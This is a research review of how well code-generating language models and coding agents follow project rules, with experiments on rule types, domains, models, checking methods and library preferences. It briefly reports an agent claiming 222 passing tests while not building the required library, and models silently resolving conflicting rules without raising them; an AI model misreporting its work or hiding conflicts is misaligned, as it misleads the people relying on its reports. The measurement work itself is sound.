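# Do code-generating language models obey project rules? Model, rule type and task as sources of variation

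## What project rules are and how compliance is measured

Language models that generate code take a request in ordinary language and return a program. Most of the request describes what the program must do, such as accept a login or sort a list. A project rule is a requirement about how the code is built. For example, a team may have settled on one web framework, banned a library, or divided its code into layers that call each other in one direction only, and it expects new code to fit. Research papers usually call such a rule a constraint. Models break these rules fairly often, and most of the experiments on how often, and on what the rate depends on, date from 2025 and 2026.

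### Three kinds of rule

A technology rule names the language, framework or database that the code must use. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), for example, required some web back ends to store their data in PostgreSQL. A dependency rule specifies which outside libraries the code may import, and sometimes which versions. One task in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) required drag-and-drop to be built on the browser's own HTML5 interface and forbade the react-dnd library. An architectural rule specifies how the code is laid out and which parts may depend on which others. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example "The UI layer must not import from the database layer". *Constraint decay* has a more demanding architectural rule, which requires four layers (request handlers, services, data models and data access), each in its own directory,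 with dependencies running from the top down.

Any of these rules can match or oppose what a model would write unprompted. Models often style React components with inline style objects, so a rule that requires separate CSS Modules files is default-opposing. Tang calls such rules "counter-intuitive".

Ordinary tests do not detect a broken rule. Dente and colleagues gave every agent the same functional specification, a web interface with 19 operations on articles, comments and users, and ran the same 291 test assertions on every result. A program written in Flask with SQLite and one written in Django with PostgreSQL can both pass all 291. So they wrote separate verifiers for the rules and counted a task as solved only if the program passed both the tests and the verifiers.

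Sharma counted how often patches passed the tests but broke project rules, and how often the reverse happened. GPT-5.2 worked as an agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks and was shown the project's rules. It produced 159 patches that passed the tests, and 49 of those broke at least one rule. Another 91 patches broke no rule but failed the tests. The automated checks that flagged the 49 raise some false alarms, so the true number may be lower, but a great many of the 49 would have to be false alarms for the gap between passing tests and following rules to disappear.

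### Where projects state their rules

The simplest place for a rule is the prompt, next to the request. Rules can also go in the system prompt, standing text that comes before the user's first message. Projects increasingly use a context file, which is a file in the repository, with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that holds instructions for any coding agent working there. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts skill files (instructions for one type of job), saved memory, and the reminders and tool descriptions that agent software inserts automatically. The user may never see some of these.

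Models work under project rules in two settings. In a single response, the model writes code from the prompt alone, so the prompt must contain all the project information the model needs. A coding agent works over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands, checking the output and trying again. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, supplies the tools and much of the text the model receives. Harnesses vary considerably. Dente and colleagues used two: Mini-SWE-Agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and lets the model issue only shell commands, and OpenHands, which has dedicated tools for editing, searching and tracking tasks. Unlike a model giving a single response, an agent can run a checker and repair its code, but it also has more steps at which it can break a rule. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

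The harness determines whether a context file reaches the model. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session but does not load AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had to add an import line to load it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, reports that Mistral Vibe loads a subdirectory's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads a file under that subdirectory. It also reports that Hermes scans each context file for signs of prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in a text) and blocks the whole file if it finds any, so the agent may break a rule that never reached the model.

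What do these files contain? Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 public repositories. The median length is between about 335 and 535 words depending on the tool. The researchers judge the files to be generally long and hard to read, and they tend to grow, because developers add instructions far more often than they delete them. The researchers labelled a sample of 332 files by hand:

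| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

A file can cover one of these topics without setting a rule. For example, it counts under architecture even if it only describes how the code is laid out. Other files do set rules, such as one browser extension's requirement that all business logic sit in the directory src/core. The share of files with a binding architectural rule is probably well below 68.1%, but the survey didn't measure it.

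### Four ways to check a rule

Following some rules leaves no evidence to check. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured compliance in real repositories and kept only instructions that are explicit (the instruction file states them outright), actionable (they prescribe a concrete step) and observable (the changed files show whether the agent took it). "Run tests before committing" is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests.

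The easiest way to check rules that do leave a trace is to search the source code for a text pattern, such as an import line that names a banned library. Dente and colleagues' database verifier searches for signs of the required database engine and of any other, skipping lock files, the machine-written lists of installed packages. The usual error is a false alarm, because a pattern cannot distinguish code from text about code. A comment explaining that the project avoids Tailwind can count as a use of Tailwind, and Tang found such mistakes in a pattern-based scorer. Patterns also miss violations, typically when the code refers to a banned library with a spelling the pattern does not cover.

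Syntax-tree analysis avoids much of this because a parser turns the source code into a tree of functions, statements and imports, in which a comment cannot be mistaken for code. McMillan required every new or changed function to begin with a particular comment, and the checking script took each function from the tree and checked the first item in its body. For architectural rules, a script can collect every import into a graph, with modules as points and dependencies as arrows, and then check for arrows from the interface layer to the database layer.

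Such analysis checks only the form of code, so a file in the services directory can be full of database code and still pass a check on directories and imports. Turning an English rule into a precise check can also introduce errors. Sharma's system, ContextCov, has language models write the checks. Across twelve repositories, the checks flagged 5,435 possible violations, and human annotators upheld 82.81% of a random sample of 384. About one flag in six was therefore a false alarm, and this figure does not cover violations that the checks missed. Some of the disagreement may reflect how strictly one reads a rule. ContextCov's check for "Use pnpm" (a package manager for JavaScript) forbids three rival tools everywhere in the repository, even if the developer had one directory in mind. Voria and colleagues, who also had a model write their scripts, tested each script on invented commits, some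 compliant and some not, before relying on it.

A third method is to run the program. Dente and colleagues required the server to create its own database tables at startup, and starting it in a clean environment shows whether it does. ContextCov checks the commands an agent issues in a similar way, using small wrapper scripts in front of tools like npm to stop forbidden calls before they execute. However, running a program tests only the paths that the tests take, and it does not distinguish rule violations from other faults. A server that crashes because of a typo fails every check, including those for rules it obeyed. Most architectural rules also do not affect behaviour, so this method cannot detect violations of them.

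The remaining rules need judgement. For example, the context file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids a component from using another component's storage keys to change it, and an import graph does not show which key belongs to which component. For such rules, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the code and the rule and decides whether the code complies. Judges are inconsistent. On Sharma's sample, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the human annotators in 85.42% of cases, a kappa of 0.61 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give). The questions given to a judge can also be faulty. Ding and colleagues had a model draft their checklists, and a human audit found just under 5% of the items ambiguous, unsupported by the evidence or otherwise defective.

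### Two compliance rates

Mechanically checkable instructions go back to IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. IFEval already measured compliance both per instruction and per prompt. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts.

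Studies of project rules use the same pair. Suppose there are N tasks, that Kᵢ rules apply to task i, and that the code obeys pᵢ of them. Then:

per-rule compliance rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ / Kᵢ)

all-rules success rate = (number of tasks with pᵢ = Kᵢ) / N

Only the first gives partial credit. Kᵢ is always six in Tang's main experiments, but it changes from run to run in the work by Ding and colleagues, who leave out conditional rules that the agent's actions never triggered. Both papers abbreviate their per-rule rate as CSR, but the two rates are not interchangeable. IFEval pools all instructions instead of averaging within each prompt first, which gives more weight to prompts with many instructions.

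The share of tasks on which a model obeys every rule can fall far below its per-rule compliance rate as the number of rules grows. If a model obeys each of six rules 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it obeys all six on about 74% of tasks (0.95⁶). With thirty such rules, it obeys them all on about 21%. Without independence, the six-rule figure could be as high as 95%, if the failures all fall on the same tasks, or as low as 70%, if no two failures share a task. An average per-rule rate of 95% can also come from five rules that the model always obeys and a sixth that it breaks 30% of the time, so the average is a poor guide for a project that depends on the sixth rule.

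Errors in checking add up in the same way. If each run had 33 checks, roughly the average in OctoBench, a judge that wrongly failed one check in a hundred at random would mark down more than a quarter of fully compliant runs. In OctoBench's own results, the choice of judge affected the all-rules rate much more than the per-rule rate. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and gave per-rule rates of 85.1% and 85.0%, but all-rules rates of 25.9% and 31.3%, respectively.

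### What "source of variation" means

This report compares how much compliance depends on the model, the kind of rule, and the task domain, meaning the kind of software, such as a web front end or a command-line tool. Each of these is a source of variation if compliance changes when it changes and the others stay fixed. Researchers measure this variation in two ways, which can give quite different results.

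The common way is a gap between averages. Take three models with these invented compliance rates:

| | Ordinary rules | Default-opposing rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Model B | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Model C | 100% | 88% | 94% |

An experimenter who tests models A and B finds a gap of 16 points between the models and 24 points between the kinds of rule. Another who tests A and C finds gaps of 1 and 11 points, and might well report that the choice of model hardly matters. Neither has made a mistake, because the gaps depend as much on which rules they sampled as on which models. A set of milder default-opposing rules would also shrink the gap between the kinds of rule.

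The other way is to ask what share of the total variance each factor accounts for. This calls for a crossed design, in which every model meets every rule on every task, preferably several times. The researcher can then split the spread in the scores into parts:

total variance = model + rule + task + interactions + chance

For A and B in the table (one task, no chance variation), the model accounts for 25% of the variance, the kind of rule for 56%, and the interaction between them for 19%. The interaction arises because B trails A by 2 points on ordinary rules but by 30 on default-opposing ones, a difference that the average gaps don't show. Crossing models with rules also separates the effect of a weaker model from that of harder rules. The shares still depend on which models, rules and tasks are sampled; with A and C, for example, the model's share drops below 1%. Only a wide selection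 of all three reduces this problem.

Few studies come close to the ideal of a crossed design. Tang ranks the factors by the gaps between averages and describes the ranking as "not a formal variance decomposition". Dente and colleagues compare pairs of tasks that are identical except for one rule, so differences between tasks can't be mistaken for the effect of the rule, but the result is still a gap rather than a variance decomposition. McMillan ran each of five tasks ten times under every arrangement of context files in the main repository and fitted a mixed model with task as a random effect, which treats the five tasks as draws from a larger population and allows for the spread between them. This is close to a crossed design, but it covers only one rule.

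Interactions between factors can have large effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment that crossed output format, an assigned persona and urgent wording in prompts to five OpenAI models. Some additions that did no harm alone caused large drops in combination. The GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and o3-mini did better with a structured output format. The numbers do not transfer to project rules, because the experiment varied features of the prompt and used short Python functions as tasks. But interactions probably complicate the measurement of project rules too, so a gap measured for one factor on one model may shrink or reverse on another.

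## A single-file experiment comparing rule type, task domain and model

Teams that send their project rules with every prompt pay for every word. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (April 2026), Tang tested whether a short coded header could replace rules written in full sentences. The experiments also varied the kind of rule, the task domain and the model. Results differed by about 9 points between kinds of rule, 7 between task domains, 2 between models, and almost nothing between ways of writing the rules. The gaps between kinds of rule and between domains come largely from the same two rules, so they are not really separate findings.

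### Twelve tasks with six rules each

The main experiment had twelve tasks, four each in web front ends, back ends and Python tools. Each task came with six rules, one for each of six fixed slots. Tang chose default-opposing rules for the styling and method slots and ordinary rules for the other four. The invented example below follows Tang's slots and uses the kind of rule Tang tested.

| Slot | Long form | Compact form |
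|---|---|---|
| Language and framework | Write the component in TypeScript, using React. | TS, React |
| Styling or banned dependency | Style the component with CSS Modules. Do not use Tailwind. | CSS Modules, no Tailwind |
| Method | Build drag-and-drop on the browser's own HTML5 interface, without a drag-and-drop library. | HTML5 drag, no dnd lib |
| Architecture | Manage all state through the useReducer hook. | useReducer |
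| Output format | Return everything in a single file. | single file |
| Dependencies | Do not import any package except React. | React only |

In each run, one model call wrote a design document, another wrote the code, and a third audited the code against the rules. Tang wrote the rules in three ways (the compact header, full prose and a shortened prose version) and got 247 complete runs, split almost evenly among the three versions. A script then checked all six rules in each complete run, for a total of 1,482 checks. The compliance rates exclude incomplete runs, which made up 14% of DeepSeek's runs.

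| Comparison | Compliance | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and default-opposing rules | 99.8% and 90.5% | 9.3 | 6.8 to 11.8 |
| Python tools and front end | 97.7% and 90.7% | 7.0 | 4.2 to 9.8 |
| DeepSeek and Claude Opus | 96.7% and 94.4% | 2.3 | includes zero |
| Full prose and compact header | about 97% each | 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.6 |

The model comparison comes from a separate and much smaller experiment.

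These rates are very high. The best system in *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents in real repositories, obeyed only 70.1% of individual rules. Tang's models wrote one short program from scratch and had six rules to remember, four of which required things the models would probably have done anyway.

### Two styling rules behind most of the failures

The script's final count is 47 failures, with 26 in the styling slot, 20 in the method slot, 1 in the architecture slot and none in the other three.

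Tang attributes 36 of the 47 to default habits, and all 36 involve two front-end rules. One task required separate CSS Modules files, but in 17 of its 21 runs the model wrote inline style objects into the component. Another task banned inline styles and also expected CSS Modules. The model broke the ban in 19 of its 21 runs, sometimes with Tailwind classes.

The experiment had 24 default-opposing rules, two for each task. With the two styling rules and their 36 failures excluded, the models broke the remaining 22 rules in 10 of 452 checks (2.2%). They broke ordinary rules in 1 of 988 checks (0.1%). The models still broke default-opposing rules more often, but by about 2 percentage points instead of 9.

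The same two rules also produce the domain gap, since both belong to front-end tasks. Every front-end failure that Tang describes concerns styling, so the data give no reason to think that front-end work makes models less likely to follow rules in general. If two of the Python tasks had included equally unpopular rules, the gap might have closed or reversed.

The confidence intervals are narrow because Tang repeated each task about 21 times. Repetition shows how reliably models break a particular rule, but not how they would treat another rule that opposes their defaults. For that question, the sample is 24 rules, and models broke two of them nearly every time.

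Tang saw the problem and ran an extension with no styling rules in it. It had four tasks (two back ends and two Python tools), with three runs of each task for each way of writing the rules, 36 runs in total, all by Opus. Each task carried two new default-opposing rules:

| Task | Default-opposing rules | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Back end | no logging module; no Pydantic data models | 0 of 18 |
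| Back end | no asynchronous functions; no pathlib | 0 of 18 |
| Python tool | no configparser, json or yaml; no plain dictionaries for storage | 0 of 18 |
| Python tool | no urllib; no f-strings | 9 of 18 |

All nine failures concern urllib, Python's built-in library for web addresses and requests. The other seven rules never failed.

Of the 32 default-opposing rules in Tang's main experiment and extension, three failed in most of their runs (81%, 90% and 100%), and the rest failed rarely or not at all. Knowing that a rule opposes a default is therefore not enough to predict that a model will break it. Tang's abstract gives the failure rate of these rules as 10–100%, which makes them sound more uniformly difficult than they were.

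### Habit as an explanation

Tang proposes that models have habitual ways of implementing common jobs, and that these habits affect whether they follow a rule. Compliance is nearly perfect when the rule matches the habit, and otherwise depends on how strong the habit is for that job. Styling a React component with inline objects would be a strong habit, and using the logging module in a small back end would be a weak one.

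The urllib failures may be an example of this competition. The rule banned urllib and told the model to use raw sockets, the low-level interface for network connections. Opus opened its connections with raw sockets, but it also imported urllib.parse, a part of urllib, to split web addresses into their pieces. Sharma distinguishes rules that an agent overlooks from rules that it overrides in favour of familiar code or a quick finish. Opus can't have overlooked this rule entirely, because it followed the part about sockets.

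Tang also suggests that Opus may have read the rule as a ban only on making requests with urllib, not on the whole library. A developer who writes "no urllib, use raw sockets" may well care only about the requests. Opus made the same choice in all nine runs, which fits a strong habit and a sensible reading of the rule equally well. A rule that explicitly named urllib.parse would distinguish between these explanations, but Tang didn't test one.

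Another weakness is that Tang classified rules as default-opposing without measuring the models' defaults. Some of the seven rules that never failed may not have opposed a default at all. For example, a model might write a small server without asynchronous functions even if no rule banned them.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, did measure many of the defaults. They ran tasks on nine models with a rule withheld, and labelled the rule according to what at least five of the nine did without it. They then tested twelve models as coding agents on 60 tasks of several turns each, with 25 to 35 rules per task. All twelve scored lower on default-opposing rules than on rules overall, by between 3.6 and 7.4 points. The overall score includes the default-opposing rules, which made up more than half of the checks (19,449 of 37,616). The average gap between default-opposing rules and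 the remaining rules is about 12 points.

That is a little larger than Tang's 9 points, and it is based on a far wider selection of 256 scored rules. But only 44% of the default-opposing verdicts rely on measured defaults. The rest rely on labels that people assigned by judgement or whose origin is unknown. A language model, GPT-5.2, also took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts, a kappa of 0.163, which is not much better than chance. I would put more weight on the 5,013 checks that scripts decided alone, where all twelve models again did worse on default-opposing rules, by 13 points on average.

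Why would a habit win against a plain instruction? Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a much simpler case, in which a model must complete a phrase without using the obvious word. The prompt might ask for the capital of France and forbid "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it, and then counted violations in 40,000 answers with the ban in place. The fitted curve is:

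probability of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever choose and 45% for one it would always choose. Among words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 where the model obeyed and 0.19 where it failed. The instruction therefore had some effect even in the failures, but not enough to prevent them. Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers.

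*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in newer models. They repeated the negated answer in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The paper attributes this to suppression that is too weak or a bias towards particular answers.

If bans on code work the same way, a rule's failure rate should rise with the probability that the model would have written the banned construct in that task. This would explain why three of Tang's rules nearly always failed and most of the others almost never did. But Rana used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and banned single words. A model told not to use inline styles still has a good alternative, unlike a model that may not say "Paris" when that is the right answer.

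*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write programs without comments, contrary to the usual practice in training data. On its English questions, 22 models from 2025, all since superseded, scored between 61.8% and 86.2%. Newer models still struggle with instructions that depart from their defaults, at least on tasks chosen to be hard. In *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), which covers office tools and not code, 30.6% of failed attempts on such tasks achieved the right outcome but broke an instruction about how to get there.

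The evidence is poor for Tang's further suggestion that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a ban requires the model to suppress something. The CSS Modules rule, a requirement, failed in at least 17 of 21 runs, while seven of the eight bans in the extension never failed. Huang and colleagues found that rules demanding an action or a minimum failed 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for rules forbidding an action or setting a maximum. Compliance seems to depend more on what the model would otherwise have written than on whether the rule is a requirement or a ban.

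### Rules that contradict each other

The task that required CSS Modules also required the model to return a single file. A CSS module is a separate file by definition, so no answer can properly satisfy both rules. The model can either import a stylesheet it doesn't supply or put the styles in the component, which breaks the CSS Modules rule.

Models kept to the required output format in all 247 runs, but most of them gave up CSS Modules. Any run that passed both checks presumably imported a stylesheet that was missing from the answer. This satisfies a script that looks for the import line, but it leaves the component without its styles.

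Tang acknowledges the contradiction and assigns five of the task's failures to a separate category, constraint conflict, in addition to the 17 under default habit. That makes 22 failures, but the task had only 21 runs. Since the output-format rule never failed, all 22 would have to be failures of the CSS Modules rule, which a run can break only once. Tang states that each failure belongs to exactly one category, so at least one of the 22 is a duplicate or belongs to another task.

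The failure rate for the other default-opposing rules depends on whether the five conflict failures are duplicates of some of the 17. If they are, 10 failures remain outside the two styling rules, as calculated above, and the rate is 2.2%. If instead all 21 runs broke the CSS Modules rule, 6 remain and the rate is 1.3%.

The bigger problem is that the contradiction was present in every run of that task, including the 17 that Tang attributes to habit. A model with no preference for inline styles might have made the same choice because it had to return one file. The task that banned inline styles may have the same flaw, since Tang describes the whole experiment as single-file code generation. If so, the 36 failures that make up most of the evidence for habit could be partly or even mostly due to impossible instructions. Rerunning both tasks without the single-file rule would settle the question,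 but Tang reports no such test.

A careful programmer given both rules would ask which one matters more, but language models often don't, even when they can detect the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that models, especially proprietary ones, are good at detecting conflicting constraints when asked to look for them, but often go ahead without raising the conflict. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found the same with pairs of opposing personas. Five small and mid-sized models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked whether the personas were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks didn't mention it.

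Some conflicts between coding rules are also hard to see from their wording. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two models were given a set of coding rules and a new rule about preserving types, and had to name any existing rule that conflicted with the new one. Both models missed a conflict with a rule on invalid input in all five attempts. Running the program on a recorded input exposed the conflict immediately, because a call that used to return 29.75 now raised an error. Even when rules were deliberately written to conflict, one model found nine of eleven conflicts and the other only five. The conflict between using CSS Modules and writing a single file is one of the less obvious ones, because neither rule mentions the other's subject.

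### Short headers

The compact header cut the text of the rules by about 71%. It shortened the full prompt by 25.5% in the design stage, 47.7% in the coding stage and 30.5% over all three stages. These reductions depend on the rules' share of the prompt, which was about 36% when they were written in full prose. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers charge for) with 200 tokens of rules, Tang estimates a reduction of about 3.5%.

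Shorter text doesn't always mean fewer tokens. Tang also tried Classical Chinese, which expresses a lot in few characters, but it saved only 4.6%. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are trained mostly on English and modern Chinese, so they break Classical Chinese into many pieces. The English header works because terms like React and useReducer take only a few tokens each.

Compliance was 97.2% with the header, 97.0% with full prose and 96.3% with shortened prose, and none of the differences is significant. For these tasks, the header appears to save space without reducing compliance.

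Whether wording matters in general is less clear. An effect of wording would show up most easily on rules that models obey only some of the time, and Tang's experiment has hardly any of those. Models obey most of its rules almost every time, whatever the wording, and break the two styling rules almost every time. A header that was noticeably harder to understand could therefore have produced much the same averages. McMillan's experiment, discussed in a later section, tests wording and file layout on a rule where compliance has more room to vary.

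### Handoffs between agents and the comparison of two models

Tang used a smaller experiment to test whether rules are lost when passed from one agent to another. The coding agent received either the design document and the original rules or the design document alone. Opus scored 94.4% both ways. DeepSeek scored 98.5% with the rules and 95.8% without them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

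The designing agent had written the content of the missing rules into the design, so the coding agent followed the design and didn't have to guess them. There were only 11 or 12 runs in each arrangement, though, and the interval for Opus extends from −6.6 to 6.6 points. The experiment also covers only a single handoff by a capable designing agent. A chain of several agents, or a longer list of rules, would offer more chances to lose a rule.

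The comparison between models uses these same runs, 48 by Opus and 35 by DeepSeek. It may not cover all twelve tasks. Two of DeepSeek's rounds together produced 18 files under three arrangements, which implies three tasks per round, although Tang refers to the 12-task benchmark when discussing the result.

An earlier analysis had put DeepSeek 33.3 points behind Opus. Tang then compared checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, and found that those 18 files were identical, though they were supposed to answer different tasks. The error came from WorkBuddy, the Tencent coding assistant through which Tang ran the models. After Tang discarded the files and ran further rounds, DeepSeek was 2.3 points ahead.

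Although the study involved eleven models, its evidence on how much the model matters comes from comparing two, on tasks where both score around 95%. That can't support a general claim that the choice of model is unimportant. Huang and colleagues tested twelve models on harder tasks and found overall scores from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. This spread of nearly 14 points is larger than Tang's gap between kinds of rule. However, the models tended to break the same rules. On average, each model's pass rates across the rules had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the whole group.

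### Corrections to the scores

Of the 73 failures Tang's script originally reported, 26, or more than a third, were false alarms. Six disappeared when Tang fixed the check for one back-end rule, because the check had misread code that creates an empty container. A review of the remaining 67 found the other 20, which came from five bugs: the script matched CSS class names too broadly, flagged banned words in comments, confused variables with modules of the same name, didn't recognise some standard libraries, and mishandled capital letters.

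Tang deserves credit for publishing this, and the remaining 47 failures are probably scored correctly. The review is less informative about missed violations, because it covered every reported failure but only 30 of the roughly 1,400 passes. Even if all 30 were correct, up to about 10% of the passes, or some 140, could be missed violations by the usual statistical margin. A second version of the scorer, written with Gemini, gave identical results, but it would share any gaps in the scoring rules. It is also unclear who did the review, since Tang describes it in one place as the author's own work and in another as the work of four language models.

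Some of the published figures seem to predate the corrections. The averages for front-end and Python tasks imply at least 55 failures, more than the final total for all three domains. Recounting from the final list gives about 92% for the front end and 99% for Python tools, so the gap stays at roughly 7 points. Tang's failure rates for each way of writing the rules in the method slot imply about 38 failures, but the final count is 20.

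The old scores matter most for Tang's claim that models overestimate compliance. Part of the original evidence was DeepSeek's assessment of its own work, which Tang withdrew along with the identical files. The remaining evidence comes from the auditing stage of the main experiment, where Opus checked the finished code. Opus passed 29 checks that the script had failed and failed 11 that the script had passed. Overall, Opus passed 96.3% of checks and the script passed 95.0%, and Tang concludes that Opus was too lenient.

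But 95.0% is almost exactly the pass rate that 73 failures in 1,482 checks would give. With the final count of 47 failures, the script's pass rate is 96.8%, slightly above the auditor's. The corrections turned 26 failures into passes, while the auditor had passed a net total of only 18 more checks than the script. So the script was probably wrong in some of the 29 cases where the auditor was supposedly lenient. Tang's advice to check rules with a program instead of trusting a model's report may still be good, but this comparison doesn't support it.

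## Dependency rules: preferred libraries and required versions

Tang decided which rules opposed a default without first recording what the models wrote when no rule applied. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) recorded which libraries and languages models used when the choice was left open. They tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the general pattern matters more than which library ranked first.

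### What models choose without a rule

The first experiment used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions. None of the task descriptions named a library from its reference solution. Each of the eight models answered each task three times, and all of them used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. The paper's abstract instead reports that up to 45% of the tasks where NumPy was imported had a reference solution that didn't use it.

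Neither figure proves that NumPy was unnecessary, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task. The prompt also required an external library, which excluded plain Python, although other wordings gave similar results. The number of different libraries each model used is poor evidence of a narrow range. Twist and colleagues found it striking that each model used only 32 to 39, but the reference solutions for the same tasks used 34.

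The models also wrote the initial code for five kinds of new project, 100 times each. Two of the five show how much the default depends on the model:

| Model | Web server | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Flask 98%, FastAPI 2% | TensorFlow 97%, PyTorch 3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Flask 100% | TensorFlow 85%, PyTorch 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FastAPI 48%, Flask 39% | PyTorch 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Flask 69%, FastAPI 23% | TensorFlow 75%, PyTorch 25% |
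| Mistral-7B | Flask 100% | Keras 100% |
| Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | Flask 100% | TensorFlow 100% |

A rule requiring PyTorch would have opposed the default of seven models and matched Sonnet's. Whether a rule opposes a default therefore depends on the model. Labels based on what most models do, like those in *Harness-IF*, don't show this variation.

To study the choice of programming language, Twist and colleagues used five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust. The choice also varied by task. Seven of the eight models mostly wrote the trading platform in Python, but only two did so for a web server that handles many requests at once.

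Twist and colleagues tested whether models follow their own advice by asking them to rank the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Some models left Python off the list and then wrote the project in Python. For libraries, the recommended and actual rankings were significantly correlated in 9 of 40 combinations. This test reveals little when a model uses the same library in all 100 runs, because there is almost nothing to rank. The language result is more informative, since the models could name better options and still used something else.

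These preferences don't measure disobedience, because the models were given no rule to follow. They help predict which rules will oppose a model's default, but not how often the model will break those rules. For example, models rarely or never broke most of Tang's rules that opposed a default.

Preferences in an empty project may also carry over poorly to an existing one, where the code already uses certain libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined changes that coding agents had proposed to real repositories. Agents imported libraries in 29.5% of these changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. The ANCHOR benchmark by Zhu and colleagues contains 41 rules that restrict new dependencies, such as a ban on adding any third-party package. For most changes, agents would probably comply with such a rule even if it weren't there.

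### Rules that require a library

There are few direct measurements of compliance with library rules. Apart from the urllib ban, Tang's experiments add little information, because the other rules on frameworks and dependencies were mostly ordinary ones that models always obeyed.

Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include a harder test in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* They give an agent an established library, such as pandas, and a program to write with it. They then score the program's simplicity against an expert's version on four measures of size and complexity. A score of 100 means the program is as compact as the expert's, and 50 means it is twice as large on every measure.

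OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did not open the library's files in 24% of trials when a minimal prompt only instructed it to use the library and write little code. A longer prompt instructed the agent to read the documentation, match each requirement to a library function, and justify every remaining line of its own code. With this prompt, the share fell to 5% and simplicity rose from 48.7 to 60.4.

An agent can import a library and call its functions from memory without ever opening it, so 24% is not a violation rate. The simplicity scores are more worrying. Luna scored 44.3 without a library, so the short instruction to use one made its programs only slightly more compact. Test pass rates were also similar, at 86.1% without a library, 85.9% with the short prompt and 84.5% with the long one. A project that wants its library used therefore needs to check for that separately, and an import line is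 weak evidence of use.

*Building to the Test* (2026) reports a more blatant case from an audit of 18 runs in which agents had to deliver a reusable library. One agent reported 222 passing tests and listed the library's parts, but it had written the whole program in a single 1,758-line file, with no library directory.

### Rules that require a version

Projects often pin a library to an exact version, and code written for a newer or older version may then fail. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt names the library and version and gives the start of a function for the model to complete. The completed function then runs against hidden tests in an environment with that version installed.

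One problem requires a violin plot, a chart that shows the shape of a distribution, made with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. The plot must scale the bandwidth, which controls how smooth the shape is, to 1.5. Older versions set the bandwidth with a single parameter, `bw`. Version 0.13.0 deprecates `bw` (marks it for removal) and replaces it with two parameters: `bw_method` sets how seaborn calculates the bandwidth, and `bw_adjust` multiplies the result. GPT-4o-mini wrote `bw=1.5`, which would suit a project pinned to an older version but failed the test.

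Misra and colleagues tested the models with the problem alone, with documentation that a search system retrieved, and with a second attempt after an error message. These are the success rates on the hidden tests:

| Model | Problem alone | With documentation | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
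| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

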